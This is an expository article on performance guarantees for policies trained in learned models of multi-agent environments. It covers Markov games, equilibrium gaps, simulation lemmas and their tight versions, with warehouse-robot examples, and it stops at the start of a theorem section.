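# Performance guarantees for policies trained in learned multi-agent models: simulation lemmas, offline data and deployment

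## Markov games, learned models and the gap between them

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents, such as robots or game players, learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment. Each agent follows a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to its possible actions in every situation, and training adjusts the policy to increase a numerical reward. Trial and error on real machines is slow and can cause damage, so engineers often fit a model of the environment to recorded data, train the policies in the model and install them in the real system. The model always contains some error, and performance guarantees are theorems about how much of the performance measured in the model carries over to the real system.

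Amazon, for example, runs hundreds of thousands of mobile robots that carry shelves and packages across warehouse floors, where they can block one another. In *DeepFleet* (2025), Amazon Robotics fitted four neural networks to movement logs from these fleets and tested them on seven days of held-out data from seven floors. Each network simulated the next 60 seconds of traffic, and the researchers compared the share of time lost to congestion in the simulation with the share in the logs. The networks' errors were 3.4%, 9.6%, 14.2% and 187%.

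Suppose Amazon trained a new routing policy inside the best network and found that it cut delays by a tenth. We could not tell from the 3.4% figure whether the saving would appear on the real floor, because that figure describes traffic under the controllers that produced the logs. A new policy would send robots into combinations of places that the logs rarely contain. Amazon hopes to use the networks for routing eventually, but *DeepFleet* uses them only for forecasting.

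Another Amazon team, Liu, Iloglu and colleagues (2025), did train policies. In *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Chute Mapping*, they treated each package destination as an agent that requests sorting chutes, and estimated the pattern of arriving packages from past records. In a small simulated warehouse with nine demand patterns, an ordinary policy trained on all nine sent 2.16% of packages round again for lack of chute space, compared with 0.53% for policies trained and tested on a single pattern. In a larger simulation, a policy trained on one year's demand did worse on the three years before it. Both tests were simulated, so they measure only the effect of a wrong demand pattern, not of other errors in the simulator.

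Some of those other errors show up on hardware. In *Learning Multi-Agent Task Assignment and Navigation in the Factory*, Abdalwhab, Beltrame and St-Onge (2026) trained a policy in a hand-built physics simulator and successfully ran it, without retraining, on two real robots that shuttled between machines and a drop-off area. In simulation, the robots did better the more often the policy refreshed their commands, up to 120 times a second, but on the real robots that rate did worst. The real laser scanners delivered only about 34 readings a second, and communication and motor control added delays that the simulator lacked or idealised. The hardware comparison of whole-task performance rests on one run per setting.

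### The game and its policies

The usual mathematical description of such systems is the Markov game, also known as a stochastic game. In the form given by Subramanian, Sinha and Mahajan (2021), in *Robustness and sample complexity of model-based MARL for general-sum Markov games*, it has these parts:

- a finite set of agents, numbered i = 1, …, n;
- a set of states s, each a full description of the situation (for a warehouse, every robot's position, load and destination);
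- a set of actions for each agent, and joint actions a = (a₁, …, aₙ), which combine one simultaneous choice from every agent;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that state s′ follows when the agents take joint action a in state s;
- a reward rᵢ(s, a) for each agent;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which gives a reward t steps ahead the weight γᵗ.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and joint action. Whether this holds depends on how the state is defined as well as on the world. If commands reach a robot late, for example, its position is not enough to predict its movement, and the state must also include the commands still in transit. The definition also assumes that every agent observes the state, whereas real robots observe only what their own limited sensors detect.

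The discount factor γ sets how far ahead the agents plan. The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1−γ), which serves as an effective horizon. Abdalwhab and colleagues trained with γ = 0.99 and 20 decisions a second, which gives a horizon of 100 steps, or five seconds. Much of the theory, including *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* (2025), instead ends the game after a fixed number of steps H. Subramanian and colleagues note that a game of fixed length fits the discounted form if the state includes a clock and the game ends in a state with zero reward.

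A joint policy π consists of one policy for each agent, taken together. Its value for agent i is the expected discounted reward from the starting state:

Vᵢ(π) = E( rᵢ(s₀, a₀) + γ rᵢ(s₁, a₁) + γ² rᵢ(s₂, a₂) + … )

If the policies of all agents except i, written π₋ᵢ, are fixed and depend only on the current state, then agent i faces an ordinary single-agent problem whose rules do not change over time. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Decentralized General-Sum Markov Games* (2021) concludes that agent i therefore has a best response that also depends only on the current state, where a best response is a policy with the highest attainable value against π₋ᵢ. A unilateral deviation is a change in one agent's policy while all others keep theirs.

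*V-Learning* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) defines two equilibrium concepts that rest on this idea. In a Nash equilibrium, the agents randomise independently and no agent can gain by deviating unilaterally. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, the agents may coordinate through a shared random signal, and no agent can gain by deciding in advance to ignore the signal and play its own policy. Every Nash equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium.

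A single decision shows the difference between Nash and coarse correlated equilibria. Two robots meet at a junction, and each can go or wait. If one goes and the other waits, the first earns 1 and the second 0.5. If both wait, each earns 0.25, and if both go, they collide and earn nothing. There are two Nash equilibria in which one robot goes and the other waits. In a third, each robot independently goes with probability 0.6, and each earns only 0.4 on average. A traffic light that picks one robot at random to go gives each an average of 0.75. If one robot ignored the light while the other obeyed it, the first would average 0.5 by always going and 0.375 by always waiting, so obeying the light is a coarse correlated equilibrium. A policy that relies on a shared signal like this in training needs the same signal after deployment.

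### What good performance means

In a cooperative game all agents receive the same reward, so the natural measure of performance is their common return. Equilibrium is a weak standard for these games because an equilibrium can have a return far below the best attainable. Suppose two robots each receive 1 if both take the short route, 0.2 if both take the long route and 0 if they split up. Both taking the long route is a Nash equilibrium, since a robot that switches alone reduces the reward to 0, but it yields only a fifth of the attainable return.

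In a two-player zero-sum game, one agent receives reward r and the other receives −r. The first player cares about its policy's guaranteed value, which is its value against the opponent's best response, because a policy that scores well against one opponent may score poorly against another. All equilibria of a zero-sum game have the same value. Subramanian and colleagues point out that their policies are also interchangeable, so pairing one player's policy from one equilibrium with the other player's policy from a second also gives an equilibrium.

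General-sum games allow any relation between the rewards, and both properties fail. At the junction, the equilibria pay the robots different amounts. If robot A follows "A goes, B waits" while robot B follows the reverse, they collide. The usual measure in general-sum games is therefore the equilibrium gap, the most any agent can gain by a unilateral deviation:

Gap(π) = the largest value, over agents i and policies πᵢ′, of Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(π)

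The policy π is an equilibrium if the gap is zero and an ε-approximate equilibrium if the gap is at most ε. The gap is also called the Nash gap or regret. For zero-sum games, many papers report the duality gap, which is the sum of the two players' possible gains and so is at most twice the equilibrium gap. When the gap is small, no agent can gain much by deviating, but the agents' returns may still be low.

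Researchers are interested in coarse correlated equilibria, the weaker concept, because they are much easier to find than Nash equilibria. Jin and colleagues note that finding a Nash equilibrium of a general-sum game is PPAD-complete even when the game has a single step, which means that no efficient algorithm is known.

### Building a model from data

The true game is the environment where the agents will use their policies. The learned model is an estimate of its transitions and rewards. When states and joint actions are few enough to list in a table, estimation is counting:

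P̂(s′ | s, a) = (times s′ followed s and a) / (times s and a occurred)

Suppose a robot in the logs approached a junction ten times and found it clear nine times, giving an estimate of 0.9. If the true probability were 0.8, nine or more clear approaches out of ten would still happen more than a third of the time, so moderate errors like this are common. For a state and joint action that never occurred, the formula gives no estimate. Tables also grow fast with the number of agents. Ten agents with ten actions each have ten billion joint actions in every state.

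Larger systems need a neural network that generalises to cases outside the data. The standard training method is maximum likelihood, which adjusts the network to give the recorded outcomes the highest possible probability. Counting is the same method with a separate free number for every table entry. Networks differ in what they predict. The best *DeepFleet* network learned from the logs to predict each robot's next action, and a fixed program then moved the robots, making each one wait whenever another had reserved its path. The network mostly learned the behaviour of the existing fleet. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Puzzle it Out*, trained a network to predict each agent's next local observation and then assembled the global state from these predictions.

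The model's accuracy affected whether simulated data improved the policies in that work. On a StarCraft combat benchmark, a cooperative method trained on recorded data alone scored 16.81. Adding simulated data from an earlier, less accurate model lowered the score to 15.63, while adding data from the new model raised it to 19.13.

How accurate a learned model can be depends on who chooses the data. The most generous assumption is access to a generative model, which here does not mean a neural network but a way for the learner to pick any state and joint action and sample the next state as often as it likes. Theorists favour this assumption because it removes the problem of reaching rare states. In practice, the samples usually come from a simulator, so the learner can use them to estimate the simulator's transition probabilities but not how far the simulator is from reality.

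With online interaction, the agents must reach states by playing. *A Sharp Analysis of Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2020) studies a typical loop in which the algorithm computes a joint policy from the current model estimate, with a bonus for rarely tried actions, plays it for one episode, updates the counts and plans again. This loop tends to correct errors in the model, since a policy that exploits an error soon produces data that contradict it, but the agents make the resulting mistakes in the real environment.

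With a fixed offline dataset, the learner cannot collect more samples. *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* (Cui and Du, 2022) describes such a dataset as a list of states, joint actions, rewards and next states produced by some earlier policy. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) attributes the demand for offline methods to settings like medicine and education, where nobody has an accurate simulator of the people involved and experiments can harm them. The records may also omit the full state. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) infer it from each agent's own history of observations and actions in *Bayesian Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Latent World Models*. What can be learned from the dataset depends on its coverage, the extent to which it contains the states and joint actions that the policies of interest would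 visit.

### Measuring error

The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences over all outcomes. At the junction, the true probabilities are 0.8 for clear and 0.2 for blocked, and the model's are 0.9 and 0.1, so the total variation distance d is (0.1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.1. A model has one such distance for every state and joint action, and a bound may use the largest of them or an average.

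The average needs weights, and occupancy supplies them. The occupancy of a joint policy is the discounted frequency with which it visits each state and joint action:

ρ(s, a) = (1−γ) × the sum over t of γᵗ × Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The factor 1−γ makes the frequencies add up to 1. Take γ = 0.9 and a fixed joint policy under which the junction is clear at the start. At each later step it is clear with probability 0.8, regardless of what happened before. The later steps have total weight 9, so the occupancy of "clear" is 0.1 × (1 + 0.8 × 9) = 0.82. In the learned model the probability is 0.9 instead of 0.8, so the occupancy is 0.1 × (1 + 0.9 × 9) = 0.91. Value is the average reward under the occupancy, multiplied by 1/(1−γ). If the reward is 1 when the junction is clear and 0 when it is blocked, the policy's value is 8.2 in the true game and 9.1 in the model, out of a possible 10.

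Papers scale values differently, and this alone can make a bound look a hundred times tighter. Subramanian and colleagues multiply all values by 1−γ. When γ = 0.99, an equilibrium gap of 0.05 on their scale is a gap of 5 on the unnormalised scale, whose maximum value is 100.

| Quantity | Convention throughout | Common alternative | Conversion to the convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | between 0 and 1 | between 0 and some maximum R | divide rewards and values by R |
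| Value | unnormalised, at most 1/(1−γ) | normalised, at most 1 | divide by 1−γ |
| Transition error | total variation d, at most 1 | L1 distance, at most 2 | halve |
| Occupancy | adds up to 1 | adds up to 1/(1−γ) | multiply by 1−γ |
| Length of the task | discount γ | fixed number of steps H | none exact; H plays the part of 1/(1−γ) |

In zero-sum games, the second player's reward −r falls outside the range from 0 to 1. Adding 1 moves it into that range without changing how policies compare.

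### Value gap and equilibrium gap

Write M for the true game and M̂ for the learned model. The value gap of a joint policy π for agent i is the difference between its values in the two:

| Vᵢ(π; M) − Vᵢ(π; M̂) |

In the junction example, the value gap is 0.9. It compares the same joint policy in the learned model and the real environment. The simulation lemma bounds the gap in terms of the model's transition and reward errors and the horizon. For a cooperative team, the gap directly answers the opening question, because it is the part of the return predicted by the model that the team may not receive. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that a policy trained on simulated experience may adapt to the model's flaws, and such a policy is likely to have a larger value gap than one chosen without the model.

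The equilibrium gap compares different policies in one environment. For deployment, the gap in the true game is the one that matters, and it can be large even when the value gap is zero. In the earlier example of two robots that can go or wait, suppose both always waited in the logs. The learned model correctly gives each robot 0.25 when both wait, but in the unrecorded case where only one goes, it gives that robot 0.2 instead of the true 1. "Both wait" then has exactly the right value in the model and looks like an equilibrium there, but in the true game either robot would gain 0.75 by going. A model can also have the wrong values but the right equilibria. If it overstates every reward by 0.1, it overestimates the value of every joint policy, by 1 when γ = 0.9, but it has the same equilibria as the true game because the constant cancels when an agent's policies are compared.

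## The simulation lemma, step by step

The simulation lemma bounds the value gap of a fixed policy by two measures of the learned model's error. The reward error ε_R is the largest difference between the true and the modelled reward over all states and actions. The transition error d is the largest total variation distance between the true and the modelled distribution of the next state. If V is the policy's value in the true environment and V̂ its value in the model, then for every policy and every starting state

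|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R/(1−γ) + γd/(1−γ)²

A transition error can widen the value gap far more than a reward error of the same size. With γ = 0.99, values run from 0 to 100. A reward error of 0.01 adds at most 1 to the gap, while a transition error of 0.01 can add 99.

Researchers first proved the lemma for Markov decision processes, which are Markov games with one agent. In the proof below, *a* can stand for one agent's action or for a joint action.

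### The proof

The Bellman equation expresses the value of a state as the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

V(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s) V(s′)

Here r(s) and P(s′ | s) are averages over the actions that the policy takes in s. Averaging cannot increase the errors, so r and r̂ still differ by at most ε_R, and P and P̂ by at most d. Now subtract the same equation for the model, and add and subtract the term γ Σ P̂(s′ | s) V(s′). This gives

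V(s) − V̂(s) = [r(s) − r̂(s)] + γ Σ [P(s′ | s) − P̂(s′ | s)] V(s′) + γ Σ P̂(s′ | s) [V(s′) − V̂(s′)]

Each part has a simple bound:

- The difference in rewards is at most ε_R.
- The sum containing P − P̂ compares the average of one function, V, under two distributions. They disagree about where a probability of at most d goes. At worst, that probability moves from the most valuable state to a worthless one. Since V lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ), the sum is at most d/(1−γ), and discounting makes it γd/(1−γ).
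- The last sum averages the value gap over the next states. It is at most γΔ, where Δ is the largest value gap in any state.

Together, Δ ≤ ε_R + γd/(1−γ) + γΔ. Moving γΔ to the left and dividing by 1−γ gives the lemma.

The final division by 1−γ is there because the model can be wrong at every step, and the discount weights of all the steps add up to 1/(1−γ). The transition term has another factor 1/(1−γ) because a robot that ends up in the wrong state after a single wrong transition may lose all the reward it would have collected from then on. A wrong reward affects only the step on which it occurs, so the reward term has just one such factor.

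*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives this proof using the L1 distance ε_T = 2d, so its transition term is γε_T/(2(1−γ)²). The lecture notes *Approximate Planning* also use the L1 distance but leave out the factor of one half, so their transition term is about twice as large for the same model.

### Origins, and the version for games

The name "simulation lemma" comes from *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002), an earlier version of which was presented at a conference (Kearns and Singh, 1998). Kearns and Singh were designing an algorithm that explores an unknown environment, and they needed to know how many visits to a state make the estimates there reliable enough to plan with.

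Their lemma looks different from the modern one because it requires every transition probability to be accurate to within some α. For a value gap of ε, α must be of the order of (ε/(N·T·G))², where N is the number of states, T the horizon and G the largest possible return over T steps. The square comes from the proof, in which Kearns and Singh compare the probabilities of whole paths. They set aside the paths that use any transition with a probability below √α, because such paths are rare in both environments. On the remaining paths, an absolute error of α is a relative error of at most √α per step, which stays small when multiplied over T steps. Because of the square, the number of visits they require grows with the fourth power of N·T·G/ε.

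The Bellman proof tolerates a much less accurate model. If every entry is accurate to within α, then d is at most Nα/2, so an α of about 2ε(1−γ)²/N is enough. Up to constants and logarithms, Kearns and Singh need α to be the square of this. Lobel and Parr trace the change from single entries to whole distributions to a 2003 paper by Kakade, Kearns and Langford. Bounds of this type are older than the name "simulation lemma". The lecture notes *Model approximation* (2024) credit Müller (1997) with a total variation bound on the loss from planning in an approximate model.

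*R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) extended the lemma to two-player stochastic games in which the players' payoffs sum to a constant, including zero-sum games. It assumes that the model has the right rewards and that each transition probability, given the joint action, is accurate to within ε/(N·T·R), where R is the largest reward. Then, for every pair of agent and adversary policies, the average reward over T steps differs by at most ε between the model and the true game. The permitted error in the transition probabilities is proportional to ε rather than ε².

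The proof uses a chain of mixed processes. Process i follows the model for the first i steps and the true game for the rest, so process 0 is the true game and process T is the model. Neighbouring processes differ in only one step. The error from that step is easy to bound, and adding up the T bounds gives a bound on the whole gap between the true game and the model.

This argument doesn't require the game to be constant-sum or to have two players. Once every agent's policy is fixed, the joint policy assigns probabilities to joint actions, and the joint action determines the probabilities of the next state. The algebra is the same whichever agent chose each part of the joint action. The simulation lemma therefore holds unchanged for any fixed joint policy in any Markov game. It applies to each agent separately, with that agent's own reward error. The agents may coordinate through a shared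 signal, like the traffic light at the junction, provided the signal works the same way in the model and in the true game. Brafman and Tennenholtz also allow policies that depend on the whole history of play.

The formula is the same with many agents, but a small d is harder to achieve because d is now the worst error over all joint actions, and errors about individual agents accumulate. Suppose ten robots move independently given the state and joint action, and a model predicts each robot's next position with a total variation error of 0.0025. The error for all ten together can then reach almost 0.025. With γ = 0.99, the classical bound for d = 0.025 is 247.5, more than twice the largest possible value, so it guarantees nothing.

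### An exact formula for the gap

The chain of mixed processes also yields an equation, which shows where the inequality loses precision. Let W(t) be the value of a joint policy that runs in the model for t steps and in the true game from then on. Then W(0) = V, and W(t) approaches V̂ as t grows. W(t) and W(t+1) agree except at one step, where W(t+1) uses the model's reward and transition and W(t) uses the true ones. After that step, both continue in the true game. For a given state and joint action, the difference made by the step is

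g(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − r(s, a) + γ Σ [P̂(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, a)] V(s′)

W(t+1) − W(t) is therefore γᵗ times the average of g over the states and joint actions that the policy reaches after t steps in the model. Adding up these differences for all t cancels every intermediate value and leaves

V̂ − V = (1/(1−γ)) × (average of g(s, a) under ρ̂)

where ρ̂ is the policy's occupancy in the model. *Approximate Planning* proves the same identity by unrolling the Bellman equation, with an occupancy that adds up to 1/(1−γ). In matrix form, with equal rewards, it appears in lecture slides by Jamieson as Q − Q̂ = γ(I − γP̂)⁻¹(P − P̂)V, where Q is the value after a given first action. The inverse matrix equals I + γP̂ + γ²P̂² + …, which counts discounted visits.

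We can also exchange the two environments and write the same gap as an average under the true game's occupancy, with the model's values V̂ in place of V.

We can check this with the junction from the previous section, where γ = 0.9, the reward is 1 when the junction is clear, and the probability of "clear" is 0.8 in reality and 0.9 in the model. The true value is 8.2 starting from a clear junction and 7.2 starting from a blocked one. The one-step error is therefore 0.9 × (0.1 × 8.2 − 0.1 × 7.2) = 0.09 in every state. Multiplying by 1/(1−γ) = 10 gives 0.9, which matches the gap between the model's value of 9.1 and the true value of 8.2 for a clear junction.

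The simulation lemma, by contrast, bounds the gap at 0.9 × 0.1/0.1² = 9. This bound is ten times too large because the lemma assumes that a wrong transition can lose all future reward, a value of 10. At this junction, finding the way blocked reduces the reward by only 1, because whether the next step is clear or blocked does not depend on the present one.

This suggests a tighter bound when more is known about the values. *Model approximation* bounds the gap by the largest one-step error, computed with either V or V̂, divided by 1−γ. V̂ comes from the learned model, so anyone with the model can compute B, the difference between V̂'s highest and lowest values. The value gap is then at most (ε_R + γdB)/(1−γ). At the junction, B is 1 and the bound is 0.9, which equals the actual gap. Computing the bound still requires a reliable value for d, which has to come from real data.

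### Average errors, and data from another policy

A model is rarely accurate everywhere. Rajeswaran, Mordatch and Kumar (2020), in *A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that global accuracy would require data from all parts of the state space, and collecting it is often impossible and may be unsafe. They argue that a self-driving car should not need a precise model of the ways it could tumble and crash.

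The exact formula shows that the car indeed does not need one, as long as its policy stays on the road. States and actions with zero occupancy contribute nothing to the gap. The worst-case errors in the lemma can therefore be replaced by averages weighted by occupancy:

|V − V̂| ≤ (average reward error)/(1−γ) + γ × (average transition error)/(1−γ)²

The average can use the policy's occupancy in either the true game or the model, but both averages are hard to compute before deployment. Someone with only the model can simulate which states the policy visits there, but doesn't know the true probabilities at those states. Averaging over true visits requires running the policy in the real environment.

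Training a network by maximum likelihood minimises the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much worse the model predicts outcomes than the true distribution would. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most √(KL/2), so halving the bound on the value gap requires a KL divergence four times smaller. With γ = 0.99, an average divergence of 0.0002 corresponds to a transition error of up to 0.01, and the bound is already 99 out of a possible 100.

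In practice, a model's average error usually describes the policy that collected the data. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, present a version of the lemma for this case. Let ε_m be the average KL divergence between the true and modelled transitions over the visits of the data-collecting policy, and let ε_π be the largest KL divergence, in any state, between the actions of the new policy and those of the data-collecting policy. In the convention used here, their bound is

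|V − V̂| ≤ √2 γ√ε_m/(1−γ)² + 2√2 √ε_π/(1−γ)²

More data can shrink ε_m but not ε_π. Even if the model is perfect on every recorded state and action, the ε_π term remains, because the new policy may reach states or take actions that are not in the data.

The term is also large even when the policy changes very little. With γ = 0.99, it reaches 100, the largest possible value, when ε_π is only 0.0000125. If the old policy chose between two actions with equal probability, a new policy that chose one of them 50.25% of the time would already reach that limit. When several agents choose independently, the divergences of their individual policies add up, so each agent can change even less before the term reaches the limit. The bound is therefore of little direct use for a policy meant to improve on the old one. It does help explain why some methods, as Luo and colleagues report, simulate fewer than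 ten steps at a time in the learned model.

The loss can be much smaller if the dataset contains the states and joint actions that occur under the new policy, even though they occurred less often under the old one. The size of the reduction depends on how well the dataset covers them.

### The tight bound

When d is large, the classical bound exceeds the largest possible value. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) divides the error at each step into a response error, which arises even if the simulator has the right distribution of states, and a state-displacement error, which arises because the distribution has drifted. If each step can misplace a further probability of d, the drift after t steps is at most td. Multiplying td by γᵗ and summing over all steps gives γd/(1−γ)², the transition term of the classical bound. This term becomes too large because it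 uses td even after 1/d steps, when td is greater than 1, the most probability that can be misplaced.

Lobel and Parr avoid this by tracking the overlap between the model's state distribution and the true one. The overlap of two distributions is the sum, over all outcomes, of the smaller of the two probabilities, which equals 1 minus their total variation distance. The model and the true environment start in the same state, so the overlap is initially 1. From any shared state, their next-state distributions have an overlap of at least 1−d, so each step preserves at least a fraction 1−d of the existing overlap. After t steps, the overlap is therefore at least (1−d)ᵗ.

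Within the overlap, the expected rewards differ by at most ε_R. Outside it they differ by at most 1. The gap in expected reward at step t is thus at most 1 − (1−ε_R)(1−d)ᵗ, and the discounted sum over all steps is

|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1−γ) − (1−ε_R)/(1−γ(1−d))

When the rewards are exact, this simplifies to γd/((1−γ)(1−γ+γd)). One of the classical term's two factors of 1/(1−γ) has become 1/(1−γ+γd), which shrinks as the error d grows.

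| Transition error d | Classical bound | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.005 | 49.5 | 33.1 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.025 | 247.5 | 71.2 |
| 0.1 | 990 | 90.8 |

The table uses γ = 0.99 and ε_R = 0, so the largest possible value is 100. The bounds nearly agree for small errors, and Lobel and Parr show that the classical bound is the linear approximation of their tight bound around zero error. At d = 0.025, the tight bound still gives a weak guarantee that a joint policy worth 80 in the model is worth at least 8.8 in the true game.

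No tighter bound is possible if only ε_R and d are known. Lobel and Parr prove this with a two-state example. In one environment, each state leads only to itself, and the first gives a reward of 1 per step while the second gives 0. The other environment differs only in the first state, which gives a reward of 1−ε_R and leads to the second with probability d at each step. Starting from the first state, the values are 1/(1−γ) and (1−ε_R)/(1−γ(1−d)), which differ by exactly the bound.

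The same situation could plausibly arise in a warehouse. A team of robots earns 1 per step while it keeps moving, but at each step there is a 0.5% chance that the robots jam an aisle permanently. With γ = 0.99, a learned model that leaves out jams predicts a value of 100, while the true value is 66.9. The largest gaps come from errors about transitions into states that the team cannot leave.

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) still relies on the classical form. It takes Lobel and Parr's result to suggest that improvements must come from how a model is trained, not from sharper analysis of the gap. This is right for bounds that use only the size of the errors. At the junction, however, the tight bound of this kind is 4.7 while the real gap is 0.9, and the bound based on the range of the model's values gives exactly 0.9. Accounting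 for how much an error affects value can therefore improve a bound more than a sharper formula for how errors accumulate.

### Tasks of fixed length

For a task that ends after H steps, without discounting, the classical bound becomes

|V − V̂| ≤ Hε_R + dH(H−1)/2

The reasoning is the same as before, except that a wrong transition can cost only the steps that remain. An error at the first step can cost H−1, an error at the second H−2, and so on, and these numbers add up to H(H−1)/2. The policy may also depend on the time step. The tight version from Lobel and Parr, converted to total variation, is

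|V − V̂| ≤ H − (1−ε_R)(1 − (1−d)ᴴ)/d

With H = 100, exact rewards and d = 0.005, the classical bound is 24.8 and the tight bound is 21.2. With d = 0.025, they are 123.8 and 63.2. The discounted bounds for γ = 0.99 are higher, even though the effective horizon is also 100, because a discounted task has no last step at which errors stop mattering.

### Continuous states

Total variation works badly when states are positions or speeds. Suppose a robot moves exactly 1 metre and the model predicts 1.001 metres. Neither distribution gives any probability to the other's outcome, so the total variation distance is 1, the same as if the model had predicted 100 metres. With γ = 0.99, even the tight bound is 99.

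The Wasserstein distance takes nearness into account. It is the smallest average distance over which probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, so in this example it is 1 millimetre. To turn a small distance into a small value gap, the values must also be similar in nearby states. A function is Lipschitz with constant L if it changes by at most L per unit of distance. If the model's value function has the constant L_V, and w is the largest Wasserstein distance between the true and modelled transitions, the results in *Model approximation* give

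|V − V̂| ≤ (ε_R + γwL_V)/(1−γ)

*On Training in Imagination* (2026) works out the constants for environments without randomness. Let L_f and L_r limit how fast the next state and the reward change with the state and action, and let L_π limit how fast the policy's action changes with the state. If the model misplaces the next state by at most ε_dyn, the true and simulated trajectories separate by up to ε_dyn in the first step. In each later step, the existing separation grows or shrinks by a factor of at most K = L_f(1+L_π), and a new error of ε_dyn joins it. Adding up the resulting reward differences gives

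|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R/(1−γ) + γL_r(1+L_π)ε_dyn/((1−γ)(1−γK))

provided that γK is less than 1. Everything depends on K. Take γ = 0.99, an error of 1 millimetre per step, exact rewards and L_r(1+L_π) equal to 1 per metre. K can be as low as 0.9 only if the environment itself shrinks small differences between states, because a policy that reacts to the state can only raise K. The value gap is then at most 0.9 out of 100. If K = 1, it can reach 9.9. If K is above 1.01, the formula gives no bound at all.

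Smoothness is a doubtful assumption when robots share a floor. A tiny change of position can turn a near miss into a collision, which makes L_r very large. A policy may also switch from "go" to "wait" at a precise distance, which makes L_π very large. The Wasserstein form therefore suits smooth motion in open space much better than close encounters.

### Optimising in the model

So far the policy has been fixed. An engineer who trains in the model wants to know how much worse the resulting policy is than the best one available. Let π̂ be the best policy in the model and π* the best in the true environment, and suppose the value gap of every policy is at most G. Then the loss from using π̂ splits into three parts:

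V(π*; M) − V(π̂; M) = [V(π*; M) − V(π*; M̂)] + [V(π*; M̂) − V(π̂; M̂)] + [V(π̂; M̂) − V(π̂; M)]

The middle bracket cannot be positive, because π̂ is the best policy in the model. Each outer bracket is one policy's value gap, which is at most G. The total loss is therefore at most 2G. *Approximate Planning* shows that if training finds only a nearly optimal policy for the model, the bound becomes 2G plus that policy's shortfall in the model.

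The factor of two arises because the model can undervalue the better option and overvalue the worse one. Suppose one route is worth 60 and another 40, and the model is wrong by 10 about each in these directions. Both routes then appear to be worth 50, and a planner that chooses the worse one loses 20, twice the error in either estimate.

For γ = 0.99 and exact rewards, doubling the tight bound gives a possible loss of 18 for d = 0.001, 66 for d = 0.005 and 99.5 for d = 0.01. At d = 0.01, a model that is wrong about one transition in a hundred could in principle lead to a policy that is almost worthless compared with the best one.

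Average errors are harder to use here than worst-case errors because the argument involves two policies. Data gathered by running π̂ can show that the model is accurate where π̂ goes, which bounds the gap between π̂'s value in the model and its value in the true environment, but the data may not cover the places where π* would go. Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore include an extra term in their bound, the total variation distance between π*'s visitation distributions in the true environment and in the model, multiplied by 1/(1−γ). For example, if the model wrongly shows a fast aisle as permanently blocked, π̂ will avoid the aisle, and its predicted value can be perfectly accurate even though training has missed a much better policy.

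The whole argument applies to a fully cooperative game with one planner, because the planner chooses the entire joint policy for one shared reward, which makes the game a single-agent problem whose actions are joint actions. The trained joint policy is then within 2G of the best joint policy in the true game, provided the agents carry out the plan as the planner intended, including any signals and shared observations it relies on. When agents have different rewards, no joint policy is best for all of them, so the middle bracket may be positive for some agents, and the trained joint policy has to be compared with each agent's unilateral deviations instead.

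## From accurate values to approximate equilibria

When agents have their own goals, a joint policy can earn exactly what the model predicts and still be far from equilibrium, like that of the two robots that always waited. A simpler game helps to trace the cause. Two agents each choose once, to cooperate or to deviate. If both cooperate, each receives 1. If only one deviates, the deviator receives 3. A learned model has the first reward right but puts the deviator's reward at 0. (Dividing these rewards by 3 gives the usual scale from 0 to 1.)

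Mutual cooperation is then an equilibrium of the model, and its value gap is 0. But in the true game either agent can gain 2 by deviating, so the equilibrium gap is 2. No trial run of the trained policy, however long, would expose the mistake, because the agents would keep cooperating and earning the predicted 1.

To see which errors matter, we can split an agent's gain from deviating in the same way as the planner's loss in the previous section. Let π̂ be the joint policy found in the model, and let π′ be the same joint policy after agent i has switched to its best deviation in the true game. Then

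Vᵢ(π′; M) − Vᵢ(π̂; M) = [Vᵢ(π′; M) − Vᵢ(π′; M̂)] + [Vᵢ(π′; M̂) − Vᵢ(π̂; M̂)] + [Vᵢ(π̂; M̂) − Vᵢ(π̂; M)]

The middle bracket is the deviation's gain in the model. It cannot be positive if π̂ is an exact equilibrium of the model, and it is at most η if the planner stopped at an η-approximate equilibrium. The outer brackets are at most the value gaps of π′ and π̂. In the two-action game, the three brackets are 3, −1 and 0, which add up to the gain of 2.

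The equilibrium gap therefore depends on the model's accuracy for the chosen joint policy and for each agent's best deviation from it. If every joint policy has a value gap of at most G, the equilibrium gap is at most 2G + η. The argument also applies to coarse correlated equilibria, where a deviating agent ignores the shared signal while the others keep following it.

Exact values for individual actions would not be enough to find the equilibrium either. Subramanian and colleagues cite a two-state game that Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman constructed in 2006, whose unique equilibrium in policies that depend only on the current state requires randomising. At that equilibrium an agent's two actions are equally good, so their values do not determine how often to play each. A planner can compute these probabilities from the transitions and rewards.

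### The theorem for Markov games

The theorem of Subramanian and colleagues concerns Markov perfect equilibria, in which each agent's policy depends only on the current state and no agent can gain by deviating alone, whatever the starting state. The restriction to the current state excludes policies like tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, unless the state records that move.

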